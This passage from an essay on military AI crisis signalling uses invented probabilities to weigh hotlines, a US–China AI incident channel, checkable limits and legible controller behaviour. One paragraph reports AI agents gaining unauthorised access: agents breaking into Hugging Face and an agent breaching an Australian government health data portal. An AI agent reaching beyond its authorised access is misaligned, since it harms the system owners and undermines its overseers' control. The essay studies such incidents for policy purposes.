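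Horowitz suggests an agreement on autonomous incidents, under which states would share information about the AI systems they deploy. The obstacles he sees are that outsiders can't observe how autonomous a system is, and that it is hard to convince anyone that an incident caused by software was an accident. He expects the agreement to work best in peacetime. This drawback is smaller than it sounds, because a navy could learn in peacetime that a rival's controller forms rings in 3 percent of its limited missions. That information would be much harder to believe if it first arrived during a crisis.

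A hotline does more for the table's time column, but its value depends on what the callers ask for. Suppose the captain who judges by human habits, and puts the chance of an attack at 64 percent, is told by the rival that a software habit produced the ring. Assume, again with invented numbers, that the rival would offer this explanation 90 percent of the time if it were true or if the boats had malfunctioned, and 60 percent of the time as cover if it were attacking. The explanation would lower the captain's estimate only to 54 percent.

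Suppose the captain's government asks the rival to pull the boats back, and they leave within minutes. The rival would do this 60 percent of the time if its purpose was limited, 30 percent if the boats had malfunctioned, since some would not obey, and 10 percent if it was preparing an attack. The chance of an attack then falls to 32 percent, or from 16 percent to 3 for the captain who knows the controller. An attacker who withdraws gives up a good position, so the withdrawal is closer to an index than the explanation is. A request to withdraw also works when the person who answers the phone doesn't know why the boats formed a ring.

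A call helps only if the other side answers. The Pentagon said that China's defense minister declined a call with his American counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

### The US–China incident channel

The governments of the United States and China first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024 and held a new dialogue shortly before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). On September 25, at the end of the visit, the White House announced a "communication channel" for AI incidents, as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported. China's State Council confirmed it the next day in nearly the same words, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two statements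 side by side. The main difference is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share, according to the Greek site InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

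In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, by the US broadcaster VOA, experts mostly described civilian incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson included deliberate attacks that use AI, and said an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

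These incidents resemble the Hugging Face intrusion more than the ring of boats, and the intrusion shows a limit of any such channel. OpenAI didn't conclude that its own agents were responsible until nine days after they began breaking in. A government can't notify its rival of an incident its own companies haven't discovered or reported. Triolo therefore said both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling each other. He thought the channel could stay useful in tense periods, depending on how well the two sides protected sensitive information. VOA reports that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, so governments already have such cases to practice on.

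In November the two governments added general commitments but few details. On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails", but he did not describe them or say when negotiations would start (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

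Bessent went further, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's call for AI to remain under human control but does not mention a military understanding or the incident channel. By November 28 neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)), and no one seems to have reported that the channel had opened.

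Bessent's understanding would not have prevented the ring even if it had worked fully, because people decided to send the boats and authorized the shadowing, and a patrol is not a major military operation. The pledge could even make the ring harder to explain, just as a state that has announced that a person approves every shot would find it harder to blame a malfunction.

### Limits that a rival can check

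Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, and Horowitz counts sixty countries that have endorsed a US-sponsored declaration on the responsible military use of AI. These promises concern who makes decisions, which a rival can't see, but a rival can check limits on what a system does, such as a minimum distance, a ban on pointing the nose at crewed aircraft, or a rule that uncrewed boats leave one side of a ship open.

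A limit of this kind would make harmless behavior easier to recognize, but it would also make any breach look much worse. Suppose half of attacks, 5 percent of malfunctions and one in 10,000 limited missions breach the limit. With the captain's original priors, the probability that a breach is an attack is then about 91 percent. That figure holds only if the controller keeps to the limit as reliably as its owner claims. If it breaks the limit in one mission in 100, because a current pushes the boats or the simulator never included a ship that turns toward them, the probability is about 79 percent, and one breach in eight comes from a controller on a limited mission. A state that exaggerates its system's reliability therefore makes its own accidents look more like attacks.

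Limits also leave room for surprises within them, as the permitted distance did for the ring. Engineers could go further and train a controller toward recognizable conduct in general, perhaps by anchoring it to human records as Diplodocus was. Or they could reward it directly for being understood. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013), by Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa, studied a small version of this problem, in which a robot arm reaches for one of two objects. A motion is predictable if an observer who knows the target would expect it, and legible if it lets an observer who doesn't know the target guess it early, for example by curving away from the other object.

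Conduct is predictable when P(maneuver | purpose) is high, and legible when P(purpose | maneuver) is high. Boats on a shadowing mission could be predictable by trailing behind the patrol ship, as most navies would, but a navy preparing an attack might trail the ship too. To be legible, the boats would have to do something an attacker would avoid, such as staying together on the side from which the patrol ship could most easily leave. An engineer could train for this by adding an observer to the simulator and rewarding the controller when the observer correctly guesses the boats' purpose. The controller would then learn to be understood by that observer, which might not reason like a foreign captain, so officers from other countries would have to test the controller.

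### What being readable costs

One objection to making military systems readable is that it gives up surprise, which Scharre's article treats as much of their value. The amount of surprise lost would vary by case. Banger understood the agent's head-on gun attacks but still lost every fight, because the agent's advantage was its aim. Even with a complete copy of Libratus's strategy, the professionals could not have known whether a particular bet was a bluff.

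Familiarity can still help a rival. A program trained only to beat the two-player version of DORA usually did so, and a rival with enough recordings of a controller could try to train something similar against it. Horowitz raises the related risk that sharing information about AI systems could reveal capabilities or help a rival make its own systems more reliable. He thinks the easiest things to share would improve safety without improving performance, like the coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, but he doesn't know what the AI equivalent would be.

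One reply is that a state could give its boats and aircraft a readable policy for patrols and another for combat, because readability matters most before a war and surprise matters most during it. This would preserve most of the military advantage, but a state planning an attack could use the patrol policy until the last moment. Its rivals would know this and give less weight to the readable conduct, much as Diplomacy players could learn little from BRBot's offers of friendship.

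Rivals who had spent years learning the patrol behavior would also quickly notice a switch to the other policy, and would have good reason to think that fighting was about to begin. They might act on that belief before anybody could establish that a technician had loaded the wrong software.
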